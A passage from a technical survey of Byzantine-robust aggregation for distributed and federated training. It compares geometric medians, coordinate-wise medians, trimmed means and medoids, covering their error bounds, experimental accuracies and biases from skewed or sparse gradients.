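The honest vectors are each about 21 units from the mean, and the Byzantine vector is 83 units away. Each honest vector therefore gets a weight of about 0.048 and the Byzantine vector gets 0.012, which reduces the Byzantine worker's share of the average from 20% to 5.9%. The second iteration reduces it to 1.5%. The iterations converge to a point about 0.04 from the honest mean, while the coordinate-wise median is 0.14 away. The bound allows an error of up to 0.65.

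The starting point matters for security. When the algorithm starts from the mean, each iteration in this example cuts the Byzantine worker's effect by a factor of only about four. If the program always stops after three iterations, the attacker can make the remaining error arbitrarily large by sending a distant enough vector, just as with an ordinary mean. Starting from the coordinate-wise median prevents this, because a distant vector then has a tiny weight from the first iteration.

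Another safeguard is to keep iterating until a test shows that the total distance is close enough to its minimum. If the total exceeds the minimum by τ, the distance bound grows by τ/(m − 2f). Malinovsky and colleagues give such a test, which the server can compute from the vectors it has. In their trial with 25 inputs, on a simple loss function with a 512-by-512 parameter matrix, eight iterations were enough in all 3,000 rounds.

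### Robust federated aggregation

Pillutla and colleagues developed their version of Weiszfeld's iteration for federated learning, in which phones or institutions train a shared model without handing over their data. Their method is called robust federated aggregation (RFA). Each device takes several training steps on its own data and returns its updated parameters. The server then computes a geometric median of these parameter vectors instead of a median of gradients.

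Many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals a weighted average to the server but hides the individual vectors. Weiszfeld's iteration works with this protocol because each iteration needs only a weighted average. The server broadcasts its current estimate, each device computes its distance from that estimate and its weight, and the protocol returns the next estimate. Pillutla and colleagues used three iterations per round, which tripled the communication.

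This arrangement relies on the devices to compute their weights correctly. A device may send corrupted parameters, but if it could also report an enormous weight, it would control the average. The server could not check for this because it cannot see the individual vectors. RFA therefore does not protect against fully Byzantine workers. According to the paper, no method built only from secure averages can do so without further assumptions.

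In the experiments, each device held the handwriting samples of one of 1,000 people or the lines of one of 628 characters in Shakespeare's plays. When the corrupted devices trained on photographic negatives or reversed text, RFA was more robust than ordinary averaging for a linear model, but the two performed similarly for neural networks. When the corrupted devices sent parameters chosen to reverse the average, ordinary averaging diverged in almost every case, while RFA still converged. With little or no corruption, the two methods made similar progress per round, but averaging used about a third as much communication as RFA.

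The convergence proof covers only least-squares regression with the same data distribution on every device. Its error bound does not improve as more devices take part, though it would if the devices' updates were first averaged in groups. In one worked example, with a quarter of the devices corrupted and over three million rounds, the proof requires about 700 devices per round.

### Nearly linear time

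Cohen and colleagues found an algorithm that takes O(md log³(m/ε)) time to find a point whose total distance to m vectors of length d is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. This is little longer than the time needed to read the vectors, which is proportional to md. The fastest earlier methods either scaled worse with m or d or slowed down much more as ε shrank.

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the total distance with a smooth function that has an adjustable parameter. As the parameter grows, the lowest point of the function moves towards the geometric median, and the algorithm follows it. Standard theory allows only small increases in the parameter, so the number of steps grows as √m. Cohen and colleagues prove that after a much larger increase, the lowest point can have moved far in only one direction. The algorithm searches along that direction first, so the number of steps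 it needs is proportional to log(m/ε).

They also give a simpler method that samples the inputs at random and takes time proportional to d/ε², regardless of m, so it is fast when a rough answer is enough. However, both methods' permitted error is proportional to the total distance, which includes the distance to the Byzantine vectors, so a worker that sends a vector at distance R increases the permitted error by about εR. Reducing ε to compensate increases the first algorithm's running time by only logarithmic factors, but making ε 100 times smaller makes the sampling method 10,000 times slower.

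Pillutla and colleagues consider it unclear whether the nearly linear algorithm is practical, and their own method keeps Weiszfeld's simpler steps.

### Taking the median over part of the gradient

Each iteration of Weiszfeld's method computes m distances over all d entries. In the earlier example of 40 workers and a billion parameters, the server has to reread all 160 gigabytes at every iteration. It can avoid most of this rereading by first computing the inner product of every pair of vectors. Every later iterate is a weighted average of the inputs, so the server can compute all the distances from these m² numbers. Computing the inner products takes time proportional to m²d, so this helps most when there are few workers.

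Acharya and colleagues reduce the cost in a different way, by taking the geometric median over only k of the d coordinates at each step. Their method, block-coordinate geometric median descent, arranges the gradients as a table with m rows and d columns and works as follows:

1. Multiply each gradient by the learning rate and add a memory vector, which is zero at the start.
2. Give each column a score equal to the sum of its squared entries, and draw k columns at random with probabilities proportional to their scores.
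3. Compute the geometric median of the m rows using only those columns, and update the corresponding k parameters.
4. Average the m rows over the unused columns, and store the result as the memory vector for the next step.

The random draw is more likely to pick columns with large entries, which tend to contain most of the gradient. The memory vector saves the rest for later, so ignoring a column delays its update instead of cancelling it. With the d/ε² algorithm for the median, the computation per step falls from d/ε² + md to k/ε² + md, up to constants.

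The memory creates a weakness because step 4 takes an ordinary mean over all the inputs, including corrupted ones. Suppose one Byzantine worker sends an enormous value in every coordinate. The median protects the k chosen columns, but the mean carries the enormous values in the other columns into memory. At the next step, the algorithm adds them to every row, including the honest ones, and the median can no longer remove them. One worker can therefore move the parameters any distance, although Acharya and colleagues give the method a breakdown point of one half. Their proof bounds the memory by assuming a limit on the size of honest gradients only. Replacing the mean in step 4 with a coordinate-wise median would prevent this attack and take on the order of md operations.

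Their convergence theorem also leaves an error that more training steps do not remove. The main term is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{m-f}{m-2f}\right)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{\xi^2}$$

where σ² limits the average squared length of an honest gradient, and ξ is roughly the share of the table's squared size that the chosen columns retain. The first factor is the one from the distance bound, squared and without the 2. If all columns have similar scores, ξ may be as small as k/d, so using 1% of them could multiply this term by 10,000. Acharya and colleagues expect ξ to be close to 1 in practice because neural network gradients are concentrated in relatively few coordinates.

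They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, using a network with about 1.1 million parameters and 32 mini-batches of 64 examples per step. The program corrupted a new random set at every step. The table gives test accuracy without corruption and with 40% corruption.

| Corruption | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Block method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
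| None | 89.4% | 83.8% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Gradients multiplied by −100 | Diverged | 82.3% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| Random noise added to gradients | Diverged | 41.0% | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| Random noise added to images | Diverged | 78.5% | 81.2% | 82.3% |
| Labels changed to "bag" | 73.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% | 84.7% |

Without corruption, the geometric median reduced accuracy by 0.4 percentage points and the coordinate-wise median reduced it by 5.6. Weiszfeld's weights may explain the geometric median's small loss. If the gradients lie at similar distances from the median, they receive similar weights, and the result is close to their mean.

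The block method matched or beat the full geometric median in these tests, perhaps because restricting the updates helped the network generalise. In another test, on CIFAR-10, ten workers held different mixtures of classes and 40% of the gradients had noise added. The block method reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.5% for the full geometric median and 23.4% for the coordinate-wise median.

Training was about three times as fast as with the full geometric median, well short of the "nearly two orders of magnitude" that the paper's introduction mentions. None of the attacks targeted the memory. Random noise partly cancels in an average, and reversed gradients are largest in the same columns as honest ones, so the algorithm tends to choose those columns and little corruption enters the memory.

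### Measuring distance in another norm: Muon

The bound on the geometric median's error follows from the triangle inequality and the fact that the median minimises total distance alone, so it holds for any norm (a consistent way of measuring a vector's length), as long as the median and the bound use the same one. Malinovsky and colleagues apply this to Muon, an optimiser that treats each layer's parameters as a matrix.

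A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure those amounts. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient matrices and, before each update, sets all the singular values of that average to about one, so the update has about equal strength in every direction the average contains. This is the direction of steepest descent when the largest singular value measures the size of a step. The matching measure for gradients is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.

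In Byzantine-robust Muon, each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its gradients, and the server combines these with a robust rule before adjusting the singular values of the result. Bolatov and colleagues had suggested this extension without analysing it. If the server uses a geometric median in the nuclear norm, the factor with 20% Byzantine workers is again 8/3, relative to the average distance between pairs of honest vectors. The convergence theorem for general losses then requires the average distance of honest workers' true gradients from their mean to be at most a constant plus a multiple of that mean's nuclear norm, with the multiple below 3/32.

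Finding a median in the nuclear norm takes a lot of computation because each distance requires the singular values of every matrix. The experiments used the Euclidean median from RFA instead. Converting that median's guarantee to the nuclear norm can weaken it by a factor of √512, or about 23, for a single 512-by-512 matrix, so the experiments do not confirm the 8/3 bound.

The main tests trained an image classifier with 11 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers, five of them Byzantine in the attacked runs. The server first averaged the workers' vectors in random pairs. With Muon, the accuracies were:

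| Aggregation rule | No attack | Reversed honest mean | Reversed mean at one tenth size | Copies of one honest worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 89.2% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| Geometric median | 88.0% | 78.4% | 83.9% | 84.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 70.3% | 28.0% | 60.3% | 64.9% |

The ordinary mean did best in every column. If five of 25 workers send the honest mean reversed, the overall average is 0.6 times the honest mean, so it still points in the right direction. Its shorter length doesn't matter because Muon discards the length. Both medians lost accuracy by defending against attacks that the mean could withstand.

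A 38-million-parameter language model, trained with Muon on short children's stories using seven honest and two Byzantine workers, also performed well under attack. With the geometric median, its perplexity per byte was 1.875 without an attack and 1.938 under the strongest of the three attacks. With AdamW, the most common optimiser for language models, and the same aggregation rule, the figures were 2.268 and 2.358. Muon gave better results, but without a run using the mean, the comparison does not show how much the geometric median contributed.

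A stronger attack on the image classifier reversed the ranking of the mean and the geometric median. In each round, the attacker tried four possible vectors against the geometric median and sent the one that moved the result furthest against the honest mean. The attacker chose the vector this way even when the server was averaging, so the attack was tailored to the geometric median in both cases. Accuracy with the mean fell from 88.7% to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the geometric median, it fell from 88.1% to 36.5%, a loss of more than 50 percentage points even though the attacker had only four vectors to choose from.

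## What a median loses when every gradient is honest

Replacing the mean with a median can lower accuracy even when no worker is Byzantine. In the Muon tests on CIFAR-10, the coordinate-wise median reached 70.3% without an attack, while the mean reached 89.2%. One possible cause is extra noise, because the median of normally distributed values varies more from batch to batch than their mean. Another is bias, because the median and mean of honest gradients differ when the gradients are skewed or clustered, and collecting more gradients does not remove the difference.

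### Extra noise

Consider a single coordinate and a large number of workers. The variance of the median is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{4\,m\,p^2}$$

where p is the density of the honest values at their median, a measure of how closely they are packed there. Statisticians compare two estimates by their efficiency, which here is the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the median. As *The spatial sign covariance matrix with unknown location* (2013) notes, the median's efficiency is proportional to p².

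For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, p is 1/(σ√(2π)), so the variance of the median is (π/2)σ²/m. The variance of the mean is σ²/m, which makes the median's efficiency 2/π, or 64%. A server that takes the median of 100 workers' values gets about the same precision as one that averages 64. The loss is smaller with very few workers, and with three the efficiency is 74%.

The median's efficiency is very different for other distributions. It is only 33% for values spread evenly over an interval, but 200% for a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp central peak and heavier tails than the normal. In the Laplace case, the median is therefore more precise than the mean.

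When all the coordinates are normally distributed, the coordinate-wise median has π/2 times the squared error of the mean in each coordinate. Its total squared error is therefore also π/2 times that of the mean, however many parameters the model has.

The geometric median does better as the number of parameters grows. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives the large-sample theory. For round Gaussian data, meaning normally distributed vectors with the same variance in every direction, it reduces to

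$$\text{efficiency}=\frac{(d-1)^2}{d}\left(\mathbb{E}\,\frac1r\right)^2$$

for d of at least 2, where r is a vector's distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations of one coordinate.

| Number of parameters, d | Efficiency of the geometric median |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

*The quarter median* (2022) gives the same result for two dimensions, where the variance is 4/π times that of the mean.

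The improvement arises because, with many parameters, isotropic Gaussian vectors all lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, about σ√d. Weiszfeld's iteration therefore gives them almost equal weights, so the geometric median is almost the mean.

If most of the variance lies in a few directions, the distances vary more and the efficiency need not approach 100%. *The spatial distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related quantiles and depths* (2014) calculates the efficiency for fractional Brownian motion, a family of random curves. Each curve has infinitely many dimensions, yet the efficiency falls from 92% for the roughest curves in the comparison to 72% for the smoothest, whose variance lies in the fewest directions. The gradients of a neural network may also vary mainly in a few directions, so a million parameters do not guarantee an efficiency near 100%.

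The same paper finds that the geometric median's efficiency is 83% for one Gaussian process but above 100% for comparable processes with sufficiently heavy tails.

Extra noise is probably not the main reason for the coordinate-wise median's 19-point drop in the Muon test. An efficiency of 64% is like discarding about a third of the workers, which seems too small a change to cause that drop. Noise also partly cancels over many training steps, whereas a bias pushes the parameters the same way at every step.

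### Where the median and the mean disagree

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives three examples in which median-based rules fail even when there are no Byzantine workers.

In the simplest case, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is zero, and the average of 101 such values is typically within about 0.1 of zero. The median is always +1 or −1, however many workers there are. No values lie near the middle, so p is zero and the variance formula above no longer applies.

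When +1 and −1 are equally likely, the median's errors cancel on average over successive steps, but a slight imbalance prevents this. If 51% of the values are +1 and the rest are −1, the mean is 0.02, but the median of a very large sample is almost always +1, which is 50 times too large.

Another example uses a smooth distribution with a single peak and a long tail on one side. Its density is

$$p(x)=\frac{3}{x^4}\quad\text{for } x\ge 1$$

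The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. Half of the values lie below 2^(1/3), so the median is about 1.26. The rare large values raise the mean, but the median doesn't depend on how far above it they lie.

To see how this affects training, suppose a model has one parameter w, the loss on an example x is ½(w − x)², and each worker sends the gradient for one example, w − x. The average loss is lowest at w = 1.5, and ordinary training settles around that value. If the server uses the median, training settles where the median gradient is zero on average, which is at w = 1.35 with three workers, 1.31 with five and 1.27 with 25. Adding workers increases the bias because the median of a larger sample tends to be closer to the population median, 1.26.

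Karimireddy and colleagues proved that there are simple convex problems, with gradients of bounded variance, on which ordinary distributed training converges to the optimum but training with either median does not. This failure occurs for any number of workers, even if all of them are honest. Their theorem does not establish how often such problems arise in practice.

Karimireddy and colleagues expect medians to be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced datasets and language tasks. They attribute part of the danger to heavy tails, but heavy tails cause no bias when the distribution is symmetric. The bias in the power-law example comes from its skewness.

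The distance guarantees in the previous sections cannot exclude such a bias, and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that no guarantee of this kind can for either median. Even if the Byzantine share is tiny, the worst-case ratio of a median's squared error to the honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean stays above a fixed positive constant. The trimmed mean has no such floor. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on its ratio that is roughly proportional to the Byzantine share, and about 0.06 for one Byzantine worker in 100.

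### A majority can hide everyone else

If h of the m vectors are identical and h is greater than m/2, the geometric median is that shared vector. The geometric median minimizes the total distance to all m vectors. Moving a distance s away from the shared vector adds s to each of the h distances and shortens each of the other m − h distances by at most s. Since h is larger than m − h, any move increases the total.

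A similar result holds for a tight cluster. If 60 of 100 gradients lie within a distance r of some point, the bound in the previous section places the geometric median within 1.34r of that point, wherever the other 40 are. The derivation doesn't assume that those 40 are Byzantine, so the bound also prevents an honest minority with unusual data from moving the median far.

Karimireddy and colleagues' remaining example shows how this can happen in a classifier. Gradients from images of the same class tend to resemble each other more than gradients from different classes do. If half of the images belong to one class and a quarter to another, most of the gradients in any round come from those two classes, and a median can discard the rest.

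One experiment used an imbalanced version of MNIST, in which each class was half as frequent as the one before. The images were shuffled and divided equally among 16 honest workers, each of which computed its gradient from one image at a time. With both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, accuracy stopped at about 75%, the combined share of the two largest classes, because the models had learned only those two of the ten classes.

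Training probably stopped there because of the class frequencies. Once the model classifies the largest class well, that class's gradients become small. The other nine classes make up about half the images, so their gradients outnumber the largest class's in about 40% of rounds, often enough for the model to learn the second class. The eight smallest classes make up only a quarter of the images, so they form a majority of the 16 gradients in fewer than one round in 100.

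The 75% figure understates the failure because the test images had the same imbalance as the training images. On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, a model that recognised only two digits would score about 20%.

The trimmed mean and centred clipping, which limits how far each vector can pull the result, did not stop at 75%. The trimmed mean's success may be less impressive than it looks, because Karimireddy and colleagues define the share it removes as the Byzantine share. That share was zero in this test, so the trimmed mean was the ordinary mean.

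### Features that appear in fewer than half of the inputs

The coordinate-wise median loses information about rare features even more completely. For example, a logistic regression that classifies messages by the words they contain has one parameter for each word. The gradient for each parameter is the prediction error multiplied by the word's count in the message, so it is exactly zero when the word is absent.

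Suppose the server receives the gradients of five messages, two of which contain the word "refund". The gradients for that word's parameter are 0, 0, 0, −0.8 and −0.9. The mean is −0.34, so ordinary training would increase the parameter. The median is zero, and it would still be zero if the two nonzero values were a thousand times larger. Whenever a feature appears in fewer than half of the inputs, the median for its parameter is zero.

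This can prevent the model from ever learning the feature. If a word appears in 10% of messages and the server takes the median over 25 single-message gradients, the word appears in a majority of them about once in six million steps. Until then, the word's parameter stays at its starting value, however useful the word is for classification. Averaging several examples before taking the median makes non-zero values more common.

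A feature can have a median gradient of zero even if it appears in most inputs. If 45% of the gradient values are positive, 20% are negative and 35% are zero, the median is zero. With an odd number of inputs, a parameter moves only if more than half of the inputs agree on the direction.

Language models have many sparse gradients of this kind. They usually store an input vector of parameters for each word or word fragment in their vocabulary, and the vector's gradient is zero when its word or fragment does not occur in the text. Most of the vocabulary is absent from any short text, so a coordinate-wise median of gradients from single short texts would leave most of these vectors unchanged.

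The geometric median does not treat each coordinate separately, so it can keep rare features. If every vector is the same common part plus its own rare feature, and the rare features are equal in size, the geometric median equals the mean. It still loses rare features when most vectors have none. If 60 of 100 vectors contain only the common part and the other 40 each add a rare feature, the geometric median is exactly the common part.

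### When the discarded part is noise

Discarding what only a few examples share may help if much of it is noise. Zielinski, Krishnan and Chatterjee (2020) used medians this way in *Weak and Strong Gradient Directions* to test a theory of why neural networks work on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise the training set. According to the theory, directions that reduce the loss on many examples reinforce each other in the average gradient and produce general knowledge, while directions that help only a few examples produce memorisation.

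Their idealised example gives each training example a gradient

$$g_i = c + u_i$$

where c is common to all the examples and u_i is peculiar to one of them. They choose axes so that no two of these parts have non-zero entries in the same coordinate. If N is the number of training examples, the expected mean gradient is c plus 1/N times the sum of all the u_i. Now divide a mini-batch into three groups, average each one, and take the coordinate-wise median of the three averages. Each u_i appears in at most one group, so the other two groups outvote it and the result is exactly c.

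The main experiments trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. One method took the median of the gradients from three groups of 88 images, which increased the running time by about 30%. A faster version took the median of the current mini-batch gradient and the previous two, which increased the running time by less than 1%.

When Zielinski and colleagues replaced half the labels with random ones, ordinary training eventually fitted both the correct and the random labels. The rolling median reached good training accuracy on the correctly labelled images but did not fit the random labels. A rolling average of the same three gradients behaved almost exactly like ordinary training, so the effect came from the median, not from using earlier gradients.

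The median also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy when all the labels were original. Lower training accuracy alone can narrow the gap, so a narrower gap does not necessarily mean better predictions on new images. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 points to lower training accuracy as the explanation. It limited the most extreme values in each coordinate instead of taking a median, and mild limits narrowed the gap without significantly changing test accuracy.

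The ImageNet results also show which images the median failed to learn. Zielinski and colleagues trained the network eight times from different starting points, stopping each run when training accuracy reached 50%. They then rated each image by the number of runs that had not yet learned it. After 90 passes through the data with ordinary training, the network had learned all the images. The table gives the results for the rolling median after the same number of passes.

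| Early runs that had not learned the image | Number of images | Training accuracy with the rolling median | Share of all images it failed to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328,400 | 99.2% | 1% |
| 1 to 7 | 530,753 | 93.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 422,014 | 61.0% | 81% |

The hardest images are a third of the dataset but account for four fifths of the failures. Some of them probably have wrong or ambiguous labels, which a model should not learn. But another experiment in the paper suggests that hard images also contain useful information. A network trained only on images that one early run had not learned was 44% accurate on new easy images and 21% on new hard ones. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. A network trained only on easy images did worse on the new hard ones, at 17%.

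A mislabelled photograph and the only correctly labelled photograph of a rare dog breed can both produce a gradient component that no other example shares, and the median removes both. The method therefore suits a dataset with many random errors better than one in which rare cases matter.

Zielinski and colleagues also found that training tended to be less stable with the median, particularly when few labels were wrong. Momentum caused similar instability, so they turned it off. They did not search for the best training settings, which may have put the median at a disadvantage.

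### Replacing one honest participant

A median limits the effect of extreme values, but a single ordinary value can still change it a lot. Xiang and colleagues measured how far an aggregation rule's output can move when one honest participant's vector changes. They assumed that every vector was clipped to a length of at most C, so any two vectors are at most 2C apart.

Suppose three of five participants send C in the first coordinate and the other two send −C, with zeros everywhere else. Both medians are C in that coordinate. If one of the three switches to −C, both medians move by 2C, to −C. The mean moves from 0.2C to −0.2C, only a fifth as far. With 1,001 participants split 501 to 500, a switch by one of the 501 still moves both medians by 2C, but it moves the mean by only about 0.002C.

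| Aggregation rule | Largest movement | With 1,000 participants, 250 of them Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with no Byzantine participants | 2C/m | 0.002C (all 1,000 honest) |
| Trimmed mean | 2C/(m − 2f) | 0.004C |
| Geometric median | 2C | 2C |
| Coordinate-wise median | At least 2C | At least 2C |

Xiang and colleagues prove only the lower limit for the coordinate-wise median, but their summary table lists 2C√d, which is far too high for a large model. In each coordinate, at least half of the inputs are as far from zero as the median or further. The squared length of the median is therefore at most twice the average squared length of the inputs, and so at most 2C². Two such medians can be at most 2√2·C apart, about 2.83C, regardless of the number of parameters.

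These worst cases require the participants to split almost evenly into distant clusters. If the values in a coordinate are normally distributed, moving one of them across the middle usually shifts the median by about one gap between neighbouring values. That gap is about 2.5σ/m, so it shrinks as participants join, as does the effect on the mean.

The worst case matters for differential privacy, which adds random noise to a result so that observers can learn very little about whether any one person took part. The amount of noise depends on the farthest one participant could move the result, even if that is unlikely. In the example with 1,000 participants, the geometric median needs 500 times as much noise as the trimmed mean.

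Xiang and colleagues tested the consequences on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 1,000 participants, a quarter of them Byzantine. Each participant held images from only two classes. Without privacy noise, the geometric median was more accurate than the trimmed mean under three of the four attacks on MNIST when both used the paper's full training method. With the noise added, neither median produced a useful model, and the trimmed mean and centred clipping were the only rules tested within the paper's method that did.

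## How batch size changes what is lost

A median discards the most information when each gradient comes from a single training example, as in many of the cases in the previous section. Averaging the gradients of several examples first reduces this loss, so the amount lost depends on the batch size. Each worker or group averages the gradients of b examples into one vector, and the server takes the median of m such vectors. "Batch size" can mean either b or bm, the total number of examples used in one step.

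Raising m makes the median less noisy but does not remove its bias, because the median of many vectors approaches the median of their distribution, not the mean. Raising b reduces both, because averages of b examples vary less than single examples and, by the central limit theorem, their distribution approaches a normal distribution, whose median and mean are equal.

### How quickly the bias falls

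Suppose one coordinate of the gradient follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are common and large ones are rare.

| Examples per group, b | Median of the group averages | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The bias is close to 1/(3b). For other skewed distributions it is approximately

$$\frac{s\,\sigma}{6\,b}$$

where σ is the standard deviation for single examples and s is their skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by σ³. The exponential distribution has σ = 1 and s = 2. Averaging shrinks the spread by a factor of √b and the skewness by another √b, which is why the error rate that Yin and colleagues proved has a term in 1/b.

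The noise in the median of m such averages has a standard deviation of about 1.25/√(bm). The bias exceeds this once m is greater than about 14b, or about 140 groups when each has ten examples. With 10,000 groups of ten, the noise is only 0.004 but the bias is still 0.033, so adding more groups barely reduces the error. In training, the bias can matter at much smaller m, because the noise partly cancels over successive steps.

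When groups are small, the median can discard a rare feature entirely. Suppose a feature appears in one example in 1,000, and the gradient for its parameter is −1 when the feature is present and zero otherwise. The mean gradient is −0.001. A group of b examples contains no instance of the feature with probability 0.999^b, which first falls below one half at b = 693. With smaller groups, the median over many groups is exactly zero.

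At b = 693 the median jumps to −1/693, which is 44% larger in magnitude than the mean. It equals the mean at b = 1,000 and is 38% smaller in magnitude at b = 1,600. These errors become small only when a typical group contains many instances of the feature.

### What larger groups cost in robustness

The drawback of larger groups is a lower tolerance for bad examples. The table shows the effect of dividing 4,096 examples into groups of different sizes. The bias is for the exponential distribution, and the last two columns apply when every bad example falls in a different group and ruins that group's average.

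| b | m | Bias | Bad examples withstood | Share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.307 | 2,047 | 50% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0.082 | 511 | 12.5% |
| 16 | 256 | 0.021 | 127 | 3.1% |
| 64 | 64 | 0.005 | 31 | 0.8% |
| 256 | 16 | 0.001 | 7 | 0.2% |

The noise stays between 0.016 and 0.020 in every row. At b = 16 it is about as large as the bias, so using larger groups removes much of the protection and makes a single step only slightly more accurate.

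How many bad examples the median can withstand depends heavily on their placement. With 64 groups of 64, it could withstand 1,984 bad examples if they filled 31 groups completely. If they land at random, about 44 are enough to reach half of the groups.

Group size affects randomly scattered bad examples in the same way as rare features. A feature found in one example in 1,000 appears in half of the groups once each group contains 693 examples, and so do bad examples that are equally common. Changing the group size therefore cannot admit rare useful examples while excluding bad ones of the same frequency.

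Holland and Ikeda (2017), in *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent*, argue that grouping examples is useful in only a narrow range of cases. When data are scarce relative to the complexity of the model, only a few groups are possible and robustness is poor. When data are plentiful enough for many groups, simpler methods that need less computation often suffice. Their method keeps every example separate and softly limits extreme values in each coordinate.

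### Grouping workers before the median

Yin and colleagues cite work on the median of means from as early as 1983. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) applies it to distributed training. The server assigns the workers to m fixed groups, averages the gradients within each group, and takes the geometric median of the m averages. A single group gives the ordinary mean, and one worker per group gives the geometric median of all the workers' gradients.

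Since f Byzantine workers can corrupt at most f groups, the proof requires the number of groups, m, to be at least 2(1 + ε)f for some fixed ε > 0. Suppose there are 1,000 workers with 100 examples each, and 20 of them are Byzantine. Putting the workers into 50 groups raises b, the number of examples per group, from 100 to 2,000, which cuts the bias from skewness by a factor of 20. But 25 Byzantine workers in different groups could then defeat the median, compared with 500 without grouping.

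For a strongly convex loss, Chen and colleagues prove that the distance to the best parameters shrinks by a constant factor each round until it is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{b}}=\sqrt{\frac{m\,d}{N}}$$

where N = bm is the total number of examples. Choosing the smallest permitted m gives an error of order √(fd/N), which is √f times the best possible rate without Byzantine workers.

The theorem also requires b to exceed a constant times d log b, so each group must contain more examples than the model has parameters. Even if the constant were 1, the digit classifier with 7,850 parameters would need about 90,000 examples per group, more than the MNIST training set contains. This condition excludes large neural networks, as does the one in the theorem for the coordinate-wise median.

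The error bound is no better than the error of one group's average, so dividing the same data into more groups makes the bound worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that their method of proof may be responsible. The exponential example suggests that they are partly right. When the total amount of data is fixed, the noise hardly depends on the number of groups, but the bias from skewness grows as the groups get smaller.

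Yin and colleagues object that the method fails if every group contains one Byzantine worker. The condition on m rules this out, but only if the server has a reliable upper limit on f when it chooses the groups.

Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2026), in *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization*, analyse the error of the geometric median in a single step. Let g* be the true gradient, and let σ² now be the expected squared distance between g* and one honest example's gradient. Their bound is

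$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{(m-f)^2}{m(m-2f)}\,(m-f)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{b}$$

They describe it as "rather crude". It grows with the number of workers because the proof replaces the largest honest error with the sum of all the honest errors. The triangle-inequality argument from the section on the geometric median avoids this. It works for any reference point, including g*, and gives

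$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g^*\|^2\;\le\;4\left(\frac{m-f}{m-2f}\right)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{b}$$

With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, the bound is 7.1σ²/b instead of 85σ²/b. Both bounds fall as b grows, but neither falls if the number of workers m and the number of Byzantine workers f grow in proportion. Without further assumptions about the honest gradients, their variance has to count as possible bias, and only increasing b reduces it.

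Berahas and colleagues add that the error from stopping the median computation early does not shrink as b grows. Chen and colleagues limit this error by discarding any group average longer than a set length before computing the median.

### Stepping along one group's gradient

Grouping can also help when there is no attacker but the gradient noise has heavy tails. If single gradients have infinite variance, so does the average of any number of them. Vukovic and Jakovetic address this case in *Robust stochastic first order methods in heavy-tailed noise* by stepping along the medoid, the group gradient with the smallest total distance to the others.

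The medoid can be far from the true gradient only if a substantial share of the groups are far from it at once, which is much less likely than one group being far away. The paper measures how heavy the tails are by a number p between 1 and 2 for which the noise's length raised to the power p has a finite average. Smaller values of p allow heavier tails. Five groups are enough to give the medoid finite variance for every p above 1, and three are enough if p is above 4/3.

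Beyond that, adding groups does not drive the bound on the medoid's squared error towards zero. Larger groups do, because the bound is proportional to

$$b^{-2(p-1)/p}$$

To reduce the bound to a quarter, groups must be eight times as large when p = 1.5 but only four times as large when p = 2, the boundary case of finite variance.

The main theorem assumes symmetric noise, which makes the medoid unbiased because reversing the sign of every group's noise also reverses the medoid's noise. This excludes the skewed distributions that cause the problems described earlier. Vukovic and Jakovetic can drop the assumption by making the groups larger at every step, but the amount of data then grows rapidly. In one 200-step experiment, group sizes that grew with the square of the step number used 13.2 million samples.

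The medoid also wastes data when the noise is well behaved. When a model has many parameters and the noise is spread over many directions, all the group gradients lie at similar distances from the true gradient, so the medoid is hardly better than a group gradient chosen at random. Its squared error is then about m times that of the full average.

Even so, it did well on CIFAR-10. Vukovic and Jakovetic trained ResNet-18 for 20,000 steps with 256 images per step, repeating each run five times.

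| Method | Groups | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 77.1% | 45 minutes |
| Coordinate-wise median of means | 3 | 76.7% | 110 minutes |
| Coordinate-wise median of means | 4 | 76.9% | 125 minutes |
| Medoid | 3 | 81.4% | 96 minutes |
| Medoid | 4 | 81.3% | 119 minutes |

The paper attributes the gain of about four points to the medoid ignoring extreme gradients from the hardest images. But the coordinate-wise median also limits extreme gradients, and it did no better than the mean. The gain may also come from the extra noise of smaller batches, which can help a network generalise, since each step with three groups follows the average gradient of only about 85 images. The experiment did not include ordinary training with batches of 85, which would have separated the two explanations and taken less computation per step.

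### The memory cost of separate gradients

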